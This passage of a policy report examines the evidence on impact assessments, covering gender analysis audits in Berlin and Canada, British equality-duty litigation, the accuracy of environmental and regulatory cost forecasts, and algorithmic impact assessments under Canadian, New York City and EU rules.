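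Expertise France, the development agency that published the case study, had an interest in stressing the check's faults because it was running an EU-funded project to improve it. Berlin's equality department had an interest in playing them down, and one of its representatives contributed to the text. An unnamed participant from the city also says in the study that officials had applied the check less consistently over time.

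The project designed an online version that skips irrelevant questions and saves an official's progress. It also planned a guide with statistics and examples for each policy area, but by October 2025 only two chapters were ready and nine more were being planned. Better statistics should reduce unsupported answers. The changes will do less to prevent late assessments, because an official can still fill in the online form the day before the bill goes to the Senate. For that reason the evaluators also recommended starting the assessment while officials are still working out what the bill should do.

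### Three audits in Canada

Canada first committed to gender analysis without requiring departments to do it, and made it compulsory 21 years later. The Auditor General, who audits the federal government for Parliament, reported on it in 2009, 2015 and 2022. Few impact assessment requirements have been reviewed so often by a body outside the departments that carry them out.

At the time of the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Gender-Based Analysis* (2009), departments were still free to decide whether to do the analysis. The full audit, published in French as *L'analyse comparative entre les sexes* (2009), covered 68 recent initiatives in seven departments:

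- For 4 initiatives (6%), the department had researched the effects on women and men and considered them when it developed its options.
- For 8 (12%), it had done no analysis but had recorded why.
- For 30 (44%), it had considered some effects but could not show that they had played any part in its options.
- For 26 (38%), there was no evidence that anyone had considered gender.

The 6% is a minimum, because the auditors could count only what departments documented. The finance department had run statistical analyses or tax simulations for 11 of the 30 initiatives in the third group. It told the auditors that the results had gone to the minister in briefing notes, but the government treated the notes as Cabinet secrets and refused to hand them over. If all 30 analyses had influenced the options, the share would rise to 50% (34 of 68). The true share is between 6% and 50%, and the range can't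 be narrowed because the notes are secret.

Even an analysis that shaped the options did not always lead to a change in the law. The auditors' example of good practice was the analysis for a bill about who keeps the family home when a marriage ends on a First Nations reserve. Officials at Indian and Northern Affairs Canada gathered data on marriage and family violence, worked with groups representing First Nations and Indigenous women, and assessed how each option would affect women and men. The bill lapsed when an election was called in September 2008.

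Canada's central agencies, which review departments' proposals before ministers approve them, were supposed to challenge weak analysis. The Auditor General told a parliamentary committee, in a statement reproduced by openparliament.ca, that the agencies had no written evidence of doing so. She recommended that they keep records of their challenges, but the government disagreed.

By 2015, when the Office of the Auditor General of Canada published *Implementing Gender-Based Analysis*, departments were doing the analysis far more often. The auditors selected 16 initiatives from four departments and found an analysis for every one, but only 8 of the analyses were complete. An analysis counted as complete if officials had reviewed relevant data, considered the views of the people affected, examined the issues raised, and either proposed a response or justified not having one. In the other 8, departments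 had concluded without adequate support that there were no specific effects on women or men.

One of these concerned a programme that pays young people to refurbish computers for schools. The industry department concluded that it had no important implications for equality, although its own data showed that women held fewer than 20% of the internships. In another case, the employment department had so little time to design a loan for apprentices that it did the analysis after the decision. It noted that women made up less than 10% of registered apprentices, but did not examine why or suggest what to do about it.

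The record was better for a programme against family violence on reserves. Officials had noted that boys who witness violence are more likely to become victims or perpetrators later, and the department funded projects that involved men and boys in prevention. It also began to collect better data on who used its shelters. Gender analysis plausibly changed these decisions, but gender is hard to overlook in a programme about violence against women, just as distance was in England's rural broadband grant.

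Departments identified relevant gender issues in 7 of the 16 initiatives and developed a response in 6 (38%). The 2009 figure was 6%, but most of the difference could come from the samples. In 2015 the auditors chose only initiatives that they thought could affect women and men differently, from departments that had committed to a system for doing the analysis. The auditors also changed what they counted, from the use of analysis in developing options in 2009 to responses in 2015.

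The 2015 audit listed the lack of a rule requiring the analysis among the main barriers. In 2016 the government required the analysis in all proposals to Cabinet and requests to the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that approves spending. It had already widened the analysis to cover characteristics such as age, ethnicity and disability, and renamed it Gender-Based Analysis Plus.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Follow-up on Gender-Based Analysis Plus* (2022) found that the new rule had limited force. A submission to the Treasury Board could still win approval with a weak analysis, so departments had little incentive to improve their data or methods. In a voluntary survey in 2021, only 39% of departments and agencies reported doing the analysis more than 60% of the time when defining the problem, the stage at which it can do most good. This figure does not support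 the auditors' conclusion that most departments did not apply the analysis early on, because a department that did so for half of its policies would also fall outside the 39%. The real figure may be lower, though, since departments were describing their own work.

| | 2009 | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the analysis | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory for proposals to Cabinet and the Treasury Board |
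| What the auditors examined | 68 initiatives in seven departments | 16 initiatives in four departments | Three central bodies, with no new sample of initiatives |
| Completion | No sign of any analysis for 26 of 68 | Some analysis for all 16 | Not counted |
| Quality | Depth of research varied widely | 8 of 16 complete | Not graded, but weak analyses could pass |
| Effect | Used in developing options for 4 of 68 | Response developed for 6 of 16 | Not measured |

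It is impossible to tell from the last column whether the compulsory rule worked, because the 2022 audit followed up recommendations to the bodies that run the system and did not repeat the tests of 2009 and 2015. The government had not measured the effect reliably either. Treasury Board staff reviewed 250 of 366 submissions in 2017 but never repeated the review, and the office that serves the Cabinet checked only three samples, which were too poorly designed to show whether departments had improved.

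### The equality duty in British courts

Neither the Commission's guidelines nor Canada's Cabinet rules give outsiders a realistic way to stop a decision because the gender analysis was poor. Smismans and Minto consider it extremely unlikely that the EU's Court of Justice would annul a law on such grounds. In Great Britain, people affected by a decision can ask a court to quash it. Public authorities there gained a specific duty on gender equality in 2007, and since 2011 a single duty in the Equality Act 2010 has covered sex, race, disability and several other characteristics. It requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations.

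In *Bracking v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2013), the Court of Appeal quashed the government's decision to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped about 18,000 severely disabled people pay for care at home. Officials understood that some recipients might no longer be able to live independently, but the court found there was not enough evidence that they had made this clear to the minister. The public sector equality duty falls on the person who makes the decision, so it is not enough for officials to know the likely effects.

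In March 2014 a new minister decided again to close the fund, this time with a fuller account of the harm. Disabled people brought a second challenge, which the High Court dismissed that December. The fund closed at the end of June 2015, three months later than the government had first planned. The ruling on the first challenge therefore changed what the minister knew and delayed the closure, but did not prevent it.

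In 2008, Ealing Council in London planned to replace its funding for Southall Black Sisters, a group that helps Black and minority ethnic women escape domestic violence, with a single borough-wide service. The group challenged the plan under the earlier race equality duty. The council withdrew the plan during the hearing, and the group kept its funding. In 2012, two students challenged the rise in English university tuition fees to as much as £9,000 a year. The High Court found that the government had not fully met its equality duties, but it refused to quash the fees because doing so would disrupt universities and students.

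In these three well-known cases, the result of a legal defeat depended partly on how committed the decision-maker was, though three cases cannot show how often a defeat changes the eventual decision. Ministers wanted to close the fund and had time to do the analysis properly, whereas Ealing Council gave up. Since 2015, judges in England and Wales have normally had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome for the claimant would have been much the same even without the legal error. This rule resembles the US Supreme Court's recent approach to environmental statements and should make it harder to win a case that would only lead to the same decision being made with better information.

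The duty has had less effect on national budgets. In 2010 the Fawcett Society, which campaigns for women's equality, sought a judicial review of the new coalition government's emergency budget. Figures from the House of Commons Library suggested that women would bear nearly £6 billion of a net £8 billion in tax and benefit changes. This calculation counts benefits as income of the person who receives them, so a cut in child benefit is mostly a loss to mothers even if couples share the money. The government conceded that it should have assessed the effect of some measures on women, but in December the High Court refused to allow a full hearing. Parliament had already passed some of the budget into law, and British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

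The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the regulator for the duty, then examined the spending cuts announced in autumn 2010. It reported in 2012 that it could not establish whether the decisions on three measures, including a cap on a household's total benefits, had fully complied with the duty.

In November 2012 the prime minister, David Cameron, told business leaders that he was "calling time" on equality impact assessments. He argued that officials already considered equality when they made policy and did not need extra forms. The law did not change. The Equality Act has never required these assessments in England, but a department still has to show a court that the minister considered the effects, and a written assessment is the easiest way to do it. Separate regulations still require Scottish and Welsh authorities to assess their policies and publish the results. Cameron's speech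 removed pressure to complete the form where nobody was likely to sue. This may have reduced box-ticking, but it may also have let officials overlook effects they would otherwise have found.

### The case that mainstreaming works slowly

Supporters of gender mainstreaming can reply that counting forms and lawsuits misses its main purpose. Smismans and Minto describe a strand of research that expects mainstreaming to change an organisation's habits, so that officials eventually consider women and men routinely. On this view, a dull assessment today may still teach an official something that improves a policy five years later. This is plausible, since American agencies changed some of their priorities after environmental law made them hire biologists. It is also hard to test, because a policy that was well designed from the start looks the same whether or not training contributed.

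The 2009 Canadian audit gives some support to this argument. All four initiatives with well-integrated analysis came from the finance department and Indian and Northern Affairs Canada, two from each. These were the only two of the seven departments that had appointed a senior official to promote the analysis, and both also trained staff regularly. The employment department offered training but had no such official, and none of its six initiatives had well-integrated analysis. Four initiatives are too few to prove much, however, and the finance department had 21 in total. The auditors' account of the family violence programme fits the argument better, because officials there had analysed gender since 2006 and improved their projects and data over several years.

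In Berlin, the quality of the checks was closely tied to what staff knew about gender. This suggests that training matters, but not that its benefits build up without further effort, since after almost 20 years new staff were often unfamiliar with the check's purpose. Comparing the bills from 2015 with those from 2022 could show whether the checks improved over time, but the published case study gives only combined results. In Canada, the equality department ran more than 30 training sessions from 2016 and wrote over 15 guides and tools, yet 77% of respondents to the 2021 survey still named a lack of time or capacity as a barrier.

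Canada's justice department had gone further than any of these. By the late 1990s it had a gender equality unit, a network of more than 50 specialists and a policy requiring the analysis in all its work. In 2004 it closed the unit, because the analysis was supposed to have become part of everyone's job, and ended the training course. Five years later officials told the auditors that they still did the analysis routinely, but they could not produce evidence, and none of the department's 10 initiatives in the sample met the standard. The habit probably faded as trained staff left and nobody taught their successors, although officials may have absorbed it so well that they no longer wrote the analysis down.

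## Whether the forecasts in impact assessments came true

An assessment can change a decision and still forecast its effects wrongly. Only an audit done after the project has opened or the rule has taken effect can show whether the forecasts were right. Most published audits cover environmental statements or the costs of regulation.

### Environmental forecasts

In an American audit published in 1987, a researcher compared 239 forecasts from a representative cross-section of 29 environmental impact statements with what later happened. Few were plainly wrong, and effects that nobody had forecast were rarer still. But only 30% were close to the outcome without qualification, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. For example, a forecast of "some decline" in the fish below a dam would be correct whether the fall was 3% or 60%, so it would be almost no help to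 an official choosing between two sizes of dam.

*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) reports a larger check, covering 865 predictions from 28 UK projects with planning permission. The researchers visited sites, interviewed people and read the files, but they could test only 488 predictions. They could not test the rest mainly because of missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and effects that depended on time.

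| Result | Predictions | Share of the 488 tested | Share of all 865 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 78.5% | 44.3% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 21.5% | 12.1% |
| Impossible to test | 377 | | 43.6% |

The published success rate of 79% covers only the 488 predictions that could be tested, of which 383 came true. Those 383 are 44% of all 865 predictions, and another 44% could not be tested. A planning committee reading a new statement cannot tell which of its predictions will prove testable, so 44% is a better guide than 79% to the share it will see confirmed. The true accuracy lies between 44%, if every untested prediction was wrong, and 88%, if every one was right. The untested predictions may well have been less accurate than the others, because authors may be vaguest where they are least sure.

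The researchers found only six effects that nobody had predicted. That is encouraging, but the lack of data that prevented so many tests could also have hidden other unpredicted effects. *Monitoring* (Bjorkland 2012), a student paper from Duke University, reports worse results for the United States. Where agencies had monitored projects, the impact statement turned out to be wrong about the size of an effect, its direction or both. Agencies may monitor mainly where they expect trouble, which would make these cases worse than average.

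Auditors also cannot check the forecasts for options that officials rejected. A decision depends on comparing forecasts for several options, but only the project that someone built has an outcome to check.

### Why regulations often cost less than forecast

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official cost forecasts for 28 rules, most of them American environmental and workplace safety rules, with later estimates of the actual cost. It counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate was within 25% of it or within the agency's own margin of error. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. If regulators understated costs to get their rules approved, one would expect more forecasts to be too low than too high.

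One explanation for overestimated costs is that industry finds cheaper ways to comply. The 1999 draft of *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* gives the example of American limits on sulphur dioxide from power stations. Analysts expected exhaust scrubbers to remove 80 to 85% of the sulphur dioxide, but they typically removed about 95%. In another case, officials had an estimate that a limit on a toxic residue in cattle would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers adapted and only three cows had to be killed.

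Some rules cost less than forecast because they achieved less. Spending under a 1976 standard for coke ovens was far below the forecast mainly because many firms did not fully comply. The two main American agencies in the sample underestimated the cost of each unit of pollution control about as often as they overestimated it. Their forecasts of total cost were wrong because they had misjudged how much pollution there was to remove, or how much the rule would remove. The benefits were probably lower than forecast too.

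An invented example in the draft shows why an audit of the total cost can mislead:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plants affected | 100 | 200 |
| Daily emissions per plant, before the rule | 100 units | 50 units |
| Daily emissions per plant, after the rule | 25 units | 25 units |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $20m | $20m |
| Total daily reduction | 7,500 units | 5,000 units |
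| Cost per unit of daily reduction | $2,667 | $4,000 |

The forecast of the total cost was exactly right, but the forecast cost per plant was twice the actual figure, and the forecast cost of each unit removed was a third below the actual figure. A minister who approved the rule because it seemed good value would have relied on that underestimate.

Fewer audits check benefits than costs, but a later set of case studies on American rules covered both. The cost forecast was too high for six of eight rules and too low for the other two, and none was within about 25%. Of 18 forecasts of benefits or effectiveness, ten were too high, six were too low and two were about right. Researchers could not rule out that a regulation meant to keep salmonella out of eggs had no effect. The largest cost error was an underestimate. In 2013 the price of the credits that fuel suppliers needed under a biofuel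 rule exceeded the government's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%.

### Whether the errors amount to bias

*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reviewed ten surveys of cost forecasts and found that overestimates outnumbered underestimates in every one. The margin was sometimes small, as in a 2005 review by the US budget office, where 16 of 40 forecasts were too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. The surveys overlap, and nine of the budget office's studies came from Harrington and his colleagues.

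Simpson, an economist at the Environmental Protection Agency, argues that audits showing overestimated costs do not prove bias. Many audits divide the forecast by the actual cost and average the results. But if a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, an unbiased forecast is $100 million. The ratio will be either 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33, so the forecaster appears to overestimate by a third.

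Counting how many forecasts were too high has a similar flaw, because even unbiased forecasts can be too high more than half the time. A rule's total cost is the cost per plant multiplied by the number of plants. Occasionally both are high, and these few very expensive rules pull the average cost above the typical cost. If each factor is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum, about 60% of rules will cost less than an unbiased forecast.

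Simpson then tested whether forecast costs differed systematically from later costs, using 18 rules from four countries. Unbiased forecasts would give a slope of 1 between the two. The slope was 0.95, too close to 1 to show bias, but with so few rules this is weak evidence that no bias exists. Only one rule came from the Environmental Protection Agency, because few studies of its rules give clear totals for both forecast and later costs.

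The spread is more troubling, with forecasts ranging from about a fifth of the later estimate to 11 times as much. Cutting every cost forecast by a fixed percentage, as the common claim that they are too high might suggest, would do little to correct such large errors in both directions.

Even a cost calculated after a rule takes effect is an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. Legal Planet's *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) describes the limit on mercury from coal power stations, which the government had expected to cost $9.6 billion a year. One expert later put the cost at about $2 billion, an industry group put it slightly higher, and another expert put it at about an eighth of the forecast. Many coal plants closed after the rule took effect, but cheap gas from fracking was also driving them out of business, so the exact cost will probably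 never be known.

### Why few people check

The agency re-examined the mercury rule because the Supreme Court had required it to consider costs. Harrington and his colleagues observe that American agencies normally have neither a legal mandate nor an incentive to check their forecasts, and that the results might embarrass them. Simpson calls such checking an "orphan activity". At best, an audit shows that the forecaster did the job competently, so most audits come from independent researchers.

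Researchers who check these forecasts have little evidence to work with. Harrington's team consulted more than 50 experts, and several were sure that detailed evidence existed on particular rules, but the team could not find it. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, found suitable retrospective analysis for only five federal rules, all from the road safety agency.

The fear of litigation that makes statements longer may also discourage exact forecasts. An opponent's expert can more easily attack a forecast that noise will rise by four decibels than one that it "may increase". Karkkainen considers predictions made before a project inevitably inexact, and would rather have agencies monitor what happens.

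Approval also removes the reason to keep following a project. The developer has its permit, and the officials have other applications to read. The finished project may also differ from the one they assessed, since American agencies often review a road when its design is only about 30% complete. *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, a 2006 proposal from AASHTO, the association of state highway departments, suggested checking 20 finished transport projects against their forecasts. It estimated the cost at $100,000 to $249,000, less than a twentieth of what the Department of Energy later paid for an average environmental impact statement. The association has since archived the proposal.

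### What follow-up duties have changed

The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) requires environmental assessments of large projects. A 2014 amendment required governments to ensure that developers carry out the promised mitigation, and to set procedures for monitoring significant adverse effects. Approvals must include monitoring measures "where appropriate". The law does not require anyone to compare the results with the forecast, so a developer can comply by measuring the noise from a quarry every year without checking it against the original assessment.

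Governments must also report to the European Commission every six years on how many assessments they do, how long these take and what they cost. The Commission's *Collection of information and data* (2024), a consultants' study of the first reports, has no figure for how many forecasts came true, because nobody had to supply one. The consultants examined 23 cases and could not put a value on the benefits.

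Muspitasari (2024), in a master's thesis based on documents and 22 interviews, found that the Netherlands, Denmark and Iceland had all written follow-up into national policy. In practice, follow-up was uncommon except for projects with large effects or major uncertainties. Starting with those projects is sensible, but their results cannot show how accurate ordinary assessments are.

Canada's Environmental Assessment Act of 1992 contained a more exact duty. Storey's *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA* quotes the Act's definition of a follow-up programme, which covers verifying the assessment's accuracy and finding out whether the mitigation worked.

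English road building has the most regular audits. National Highways, the state-owned company that runs the main roads, and its predecessors have evaluated their major schemes since 2002 (National Highways, 2026). The company's own project rules require these evaluations. Staff collect data before construction starts and compare the forecast with the outcome three years after opening (National Highways, 2024), but they sometimes cannot check the forecasts for noise and air quality. National Highways' *Post Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) factsheet* attributes this to unsuitable traffic data and to forecasts that were missing, incomplete or not comparable with the later measurements.

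The audits can produce unwelcome results. Transport Action Network's *‘Smart’ motorway reports expose costly failure* summarises the company's evaluations of 16 motorways adapted to carry more traffic, often by opening the hard shoulder. The campaign group says forecasters predicted £10 billion of economic benefits, but the schemes delivered under £2 billion, less than they cost to build. The group opposes much road building, and the delivered figure is partly a new forecast, because the evaluators had only a few years of traffic to measure. But an error that large would be hard to explain by the method alone. The error came to light because the company had to publish figures before and after the schemes were built, though the group complains that publication was late.

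Local councils can also commission audits. Councils that host new nuclear power stations paid Oxford Brookes University for two studies of Hinkley Point C in Somerset, and the later one compares predictions with conditions at the peak of construction. Glasson, who led the work, rated local jobs and training as good in many areas. Traffic was also good on many measures, including lorry deliveries, though workers' parking caused problems. The project had to keep lorry deliveries under a cap, and a forecast is more likely to come true when it is also a limit. Residents may care more about the limit than about the forecast.

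### What makes a forecast checkable

"The bypass may cause some additional noise in the village" is a forecast that nobody could ever prove wrong. A checkable version would read: "Average daytime noise at the school gate, now 55 decibels, will be about 58 three years after opening. If it is above 60, this forecast was wrong. The council's noise officer will measure it and publish the result." The rewritten forecast has four features that the original lacks:

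- **A quantity.** It names what to measure, in what unit and where, and gives the starting level. Without the 55, a reading of 58 could not show how much noise the road had added.
- **A date.** Noise may be low in the first year and rise as drivers discover the road. With no date, a defender of the forecast can always say that it is too early or too late to judge.
- **A threshold.** The author decides in advance how large an error counts as failure. Harrington's team had to supply its own 25% rule afterwards, and a different rule would have given different counts.
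- **A named observer.** Somebody has the job, and preferably a budget, before approval removes the developer's reason to help. An observer who did not write the forecast has less reason to excuse it.

*Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* says that US agencies should attach measurable performance standards to commitments to reduce harm, and arrange for monitoring and reporting. Agencies could write their forecasts in the same way.

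Authors who expect an audit can still protect themselves by forecasting a very wide range. "Between 50 and 75 decibels" gives numbers but is almost as hard to prove wrong as "some additional noise", and the test that Harrington's team used counted any result inside the agency's range as accurate. The team advised agencies that publish a maximum cost to publish a best estimate beside it.

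## Impact assessments already required for automated decision systems

In 2019 Canada's federal government introduced an impact assessment for software that helps decide, for example, who gets a visa or a benefit. Unlike an environmental impact statement, it is a questionnaire with a score, and the score determines which safeguards a department must add. New York City and the European Union have requirements that also cover private companies.

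### How answers become an impact level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. The department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before the system goes live. Systems in test environments are exempt.

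The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 106 questions. The risk questions add up to a raw score, and the mitigation questions form a separate score.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
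| Data | 16 | 55 |
| All risk questions | 65 | 169 |
| Mitigation | 41 | 77 |

If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. It then divides the score by the maximum raw score, and the resulting percentage determines the impact level. The duties below come from the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Outside review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
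|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide | No special approval |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide | No special approval |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

From Level II upwards, a department must also post a plain-language notice, analyse effects by gender and other characteristics, and explain any refusal to the person concerned. At these levels, it can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

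The deduction for mitigation can move a system down a level. Suppose a system has a raw score of 95, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 its score falls to 81, or 48%. That puts it in Level II, where the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision. Many of the mitigation points are for having a documented process, so one more document could be enough to lower the system's level.

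Officials who do not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because that option earns no credit, but for risk questions it gives a department that knows less about its system a lower risk score.

### A worked score

Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs employment insurance, has to recalculate about 300,000 claims a year when new information arrives. It trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department could then close the unchanged claims and give officers the rest. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the model a raw score of 30:

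- **Data, 18 points.** Using personal information, combining several sources and connecting to other computer systems cost 4 points each. Using people's information in decisions about them cost 2, and four smaller items cost 1 each.
- **The decision and its effects, 10 points.** Partial automation cost 2 points and the type of decision 1. Effects that were reversible and brief cost 1 each. The department chose "little to no impact" for rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment, and even that answer costs a point each time.
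- **The project, 2 points.** These were for the consequences of not using the system.

An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximum scores that applied, 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. The raw score was therefore 24% of the maximum, which is Level I. The department earned 29 mitigation points, or 63%, too few for a deduction. Level I required no outside review, notice or gender analysis, and the department recorded that it had done no gender analysis of the data.

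Three more points would have put the system in Level II. The department had assessed a similar model for a one-off backlog of old claims, and its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for that project record a "yes" to whether the area was under intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. That answer cost 3 points. For the later model the department answered "no". If "yes" still cost 3 points, the same answer would have brought the score to 33, or 26%, and with it an outside review. The officials may have been right that public interest had faded. (The earlier project scored only 27 points but was in Level II, so the maximum must have been lower then.)

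The written answers are weaker than the arithmetic. The department answered six questions with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog and freeing officers for important cases. Two of the questions were about why the effects on people's rights, and on their equality, dignity and privacy, would be small, but the paragraph mentions none of these. It gives a decision-maker nothing to use, so this part of the form was box-ticking even if other parts were not.

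Both assessments report 90% accuracy at identifying claims that would not change. The earlier one also states that only about 10% of recalculations change the benefit. If that figure describes all the claims, closing every claim without review would also be right about 90% of the time. The officials may have meant something else, but that version of the form did not require them to compare the model with a simpler rule. They estimated the harm from wrongly closing a claim that deserved a higher benefit at a median of $300 and an average of $900. For the later model, officers were to check a random sample of the closed claims by hand. Publishing the results would amount to a forecast audit, which few of the older duties produced.

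The 15% deduction also occurs in practice. A system at Public Services and Procurement Canada had 37 mitigation points, which reduced its raw score from 54 to 46. If the older maximums applied, 37 was the lowest whole number that could earn the deduction. The system would have been in Level II even without the deduction.

### Missing assessments in Canada

In the directive's early days, departments had submitted only one assessment, which the Treasury Board itself had written, according to a newspaper report cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* later counted two. By September 2023, the immigration department had published seven, more than any other department, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a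 question in Parliament. The Government of Canada later published an assessment for facial recognition in passport processing, and three months after that, in November 2025, its *Open Government Portal* added one for study permit extensions.

All seven of the immigration department's assessments gave a rating of Level II, the highest level at which software may decide without a human or senior approval. The department's tool for visitor visas, for example, sorts applications by complexity and approves eligibility in some simple cases, but leaves every refusal to an officer. The assessment cites this design as a reason to expect little or no effect on people's rights. If officials chose the design to stay out of Level III, the requirement changed the tool before it was assessed, probably to applicants' benefit. If they had always planned it that way, the assessment only described it.

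Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Is This Not Enough?* that the National Research Council's outside review of the visa tool praised its simple decision-tree method and suggested also trying more complex models. The department considered the suggestion but kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain.

Das and his colleagues found the assessment itself less informative. Only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long answer, and many of the documents it refers to are not public. They also read online discussions in which applicants worried about unexplained refusals and about waits, which one person put at more than 390 days, up from about 210. Delay can make someone lose a job or miss a family visit, and the researchers argue that the assessment does not adequately capture these harms. But only about 5% of the posts concerned visitor visas, and the posts don't show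 whether the software lengthened or shortened the wait.

It is harder to find out how many systems lack an assessment. The government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all of it. The register lists 409 systems from 42 of the federal government's more than 200 organisations. About 39% (roughly 160) were in use, and 86% of the 409 were for internal purposes. The directive can still apply to internal systems, since the visa tool needed an assessment even though only officials use it. The register's entries have fields for the developer, the data and the expected results, but the paper mentions no field for whether an assessment exists. The law professor Teresa Scassa had recommended that the register link to assessments, and she remarks in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that departments' assessments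 are supposed to be on the government's portal "(and some are)".

According to the OECD, the government assembled the register from existing material, including published assessments, freedom-of-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A system that nobody had assessed or asked about could easily be missing from it, so comparing the register with the assessments would understate how many systems have not been assessed.

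The government has acknowledged that it needs better evidence of compliance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions* proposed that each department confirm its compliance in a report and that the secretariat publish a summary. Under the amended directive, systems already in use had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada. A second version of the register is due by the end of 2026. The most useful addition would be a field where each department links to the assessment or gives its reason for not doing one.

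### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to evaluate job candidates or staff who live in the city. These employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on their website, and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool (N'dure, in *NYC Local Law 144*). The city passed the law in December 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, with fines starting at $500. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias.

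The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 0.6. The employer has to publish that ratio but can keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a published ratio could help someone suing under them. An employer with a low ratio therefore has a reason to drop the tool, or to conclude that the law does not cover it.

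Employers can often conclude that the law does not cover their tool. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, which the city's rules define as relying on the tool's score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software 40% of the weight and the interview 60% is outside the law. Employers make this judgment themselves and do not have to tell anyone.

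*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers may have used no such tool, used one that fell outside the definition, stopped using one after a bad audit, or broken the law. The share of covered employers that published the required audit could therefore be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 did.

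An environmental agency that decides a project needs no full impact statement has to record that decision in a document that opponents can challenge. New York's law would produce similar evidence if every large employer that uses no covered tool had to file a one-line declaration saying so. This would take most of them a minute, and a false declaration would be an offence that an inspector could investigate.

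In December 2025 New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). A company can commit more than one violation, so the count doesn't show how many companies broke the law, but it does show that the city missed possible violations in companies it had already checked.

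The department had most trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Job applicants were often unaware that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department also handled complaints inconsistently and has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. More careful website checks would catch employers that publish a defective audit, but to find those that publish nothing, the city would have to ask employers which tools they use.

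The city has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) reports that another state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That could be because agencies are reporting more fully or using more AI.

### Data protection and fundamental rights in the European Union

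Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to write a data protection impact assessment before they use personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. Automated scoring that decides who gets a loan is a typical case. If an organisation finds in its assessment that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards, it must consult the data protection regulator before it starts. The regulator has eight weeks to give advice, or up to 14 for complex cases, and can forbid the processing.

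The regulator can therefore stop a system, but normally hears about it only if the organisation rates the remaining risk as high. That rating brings a delay and perhaps a ban, whereas a company that rates the risk as moderate can begin at once. The number of consultations mostly reflects how organisations rate their own risk. A low number could mean that their safeguards work or that they rate the risk too low, much as an employer's missing bias audit in New York can have several explanations.

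Courts can review the grading later. In a case about South Wales police using facial recognition, brought under a parallel UK duty, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient. The court found that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the assessment had not properly addressed the resulting risks to people's rights.

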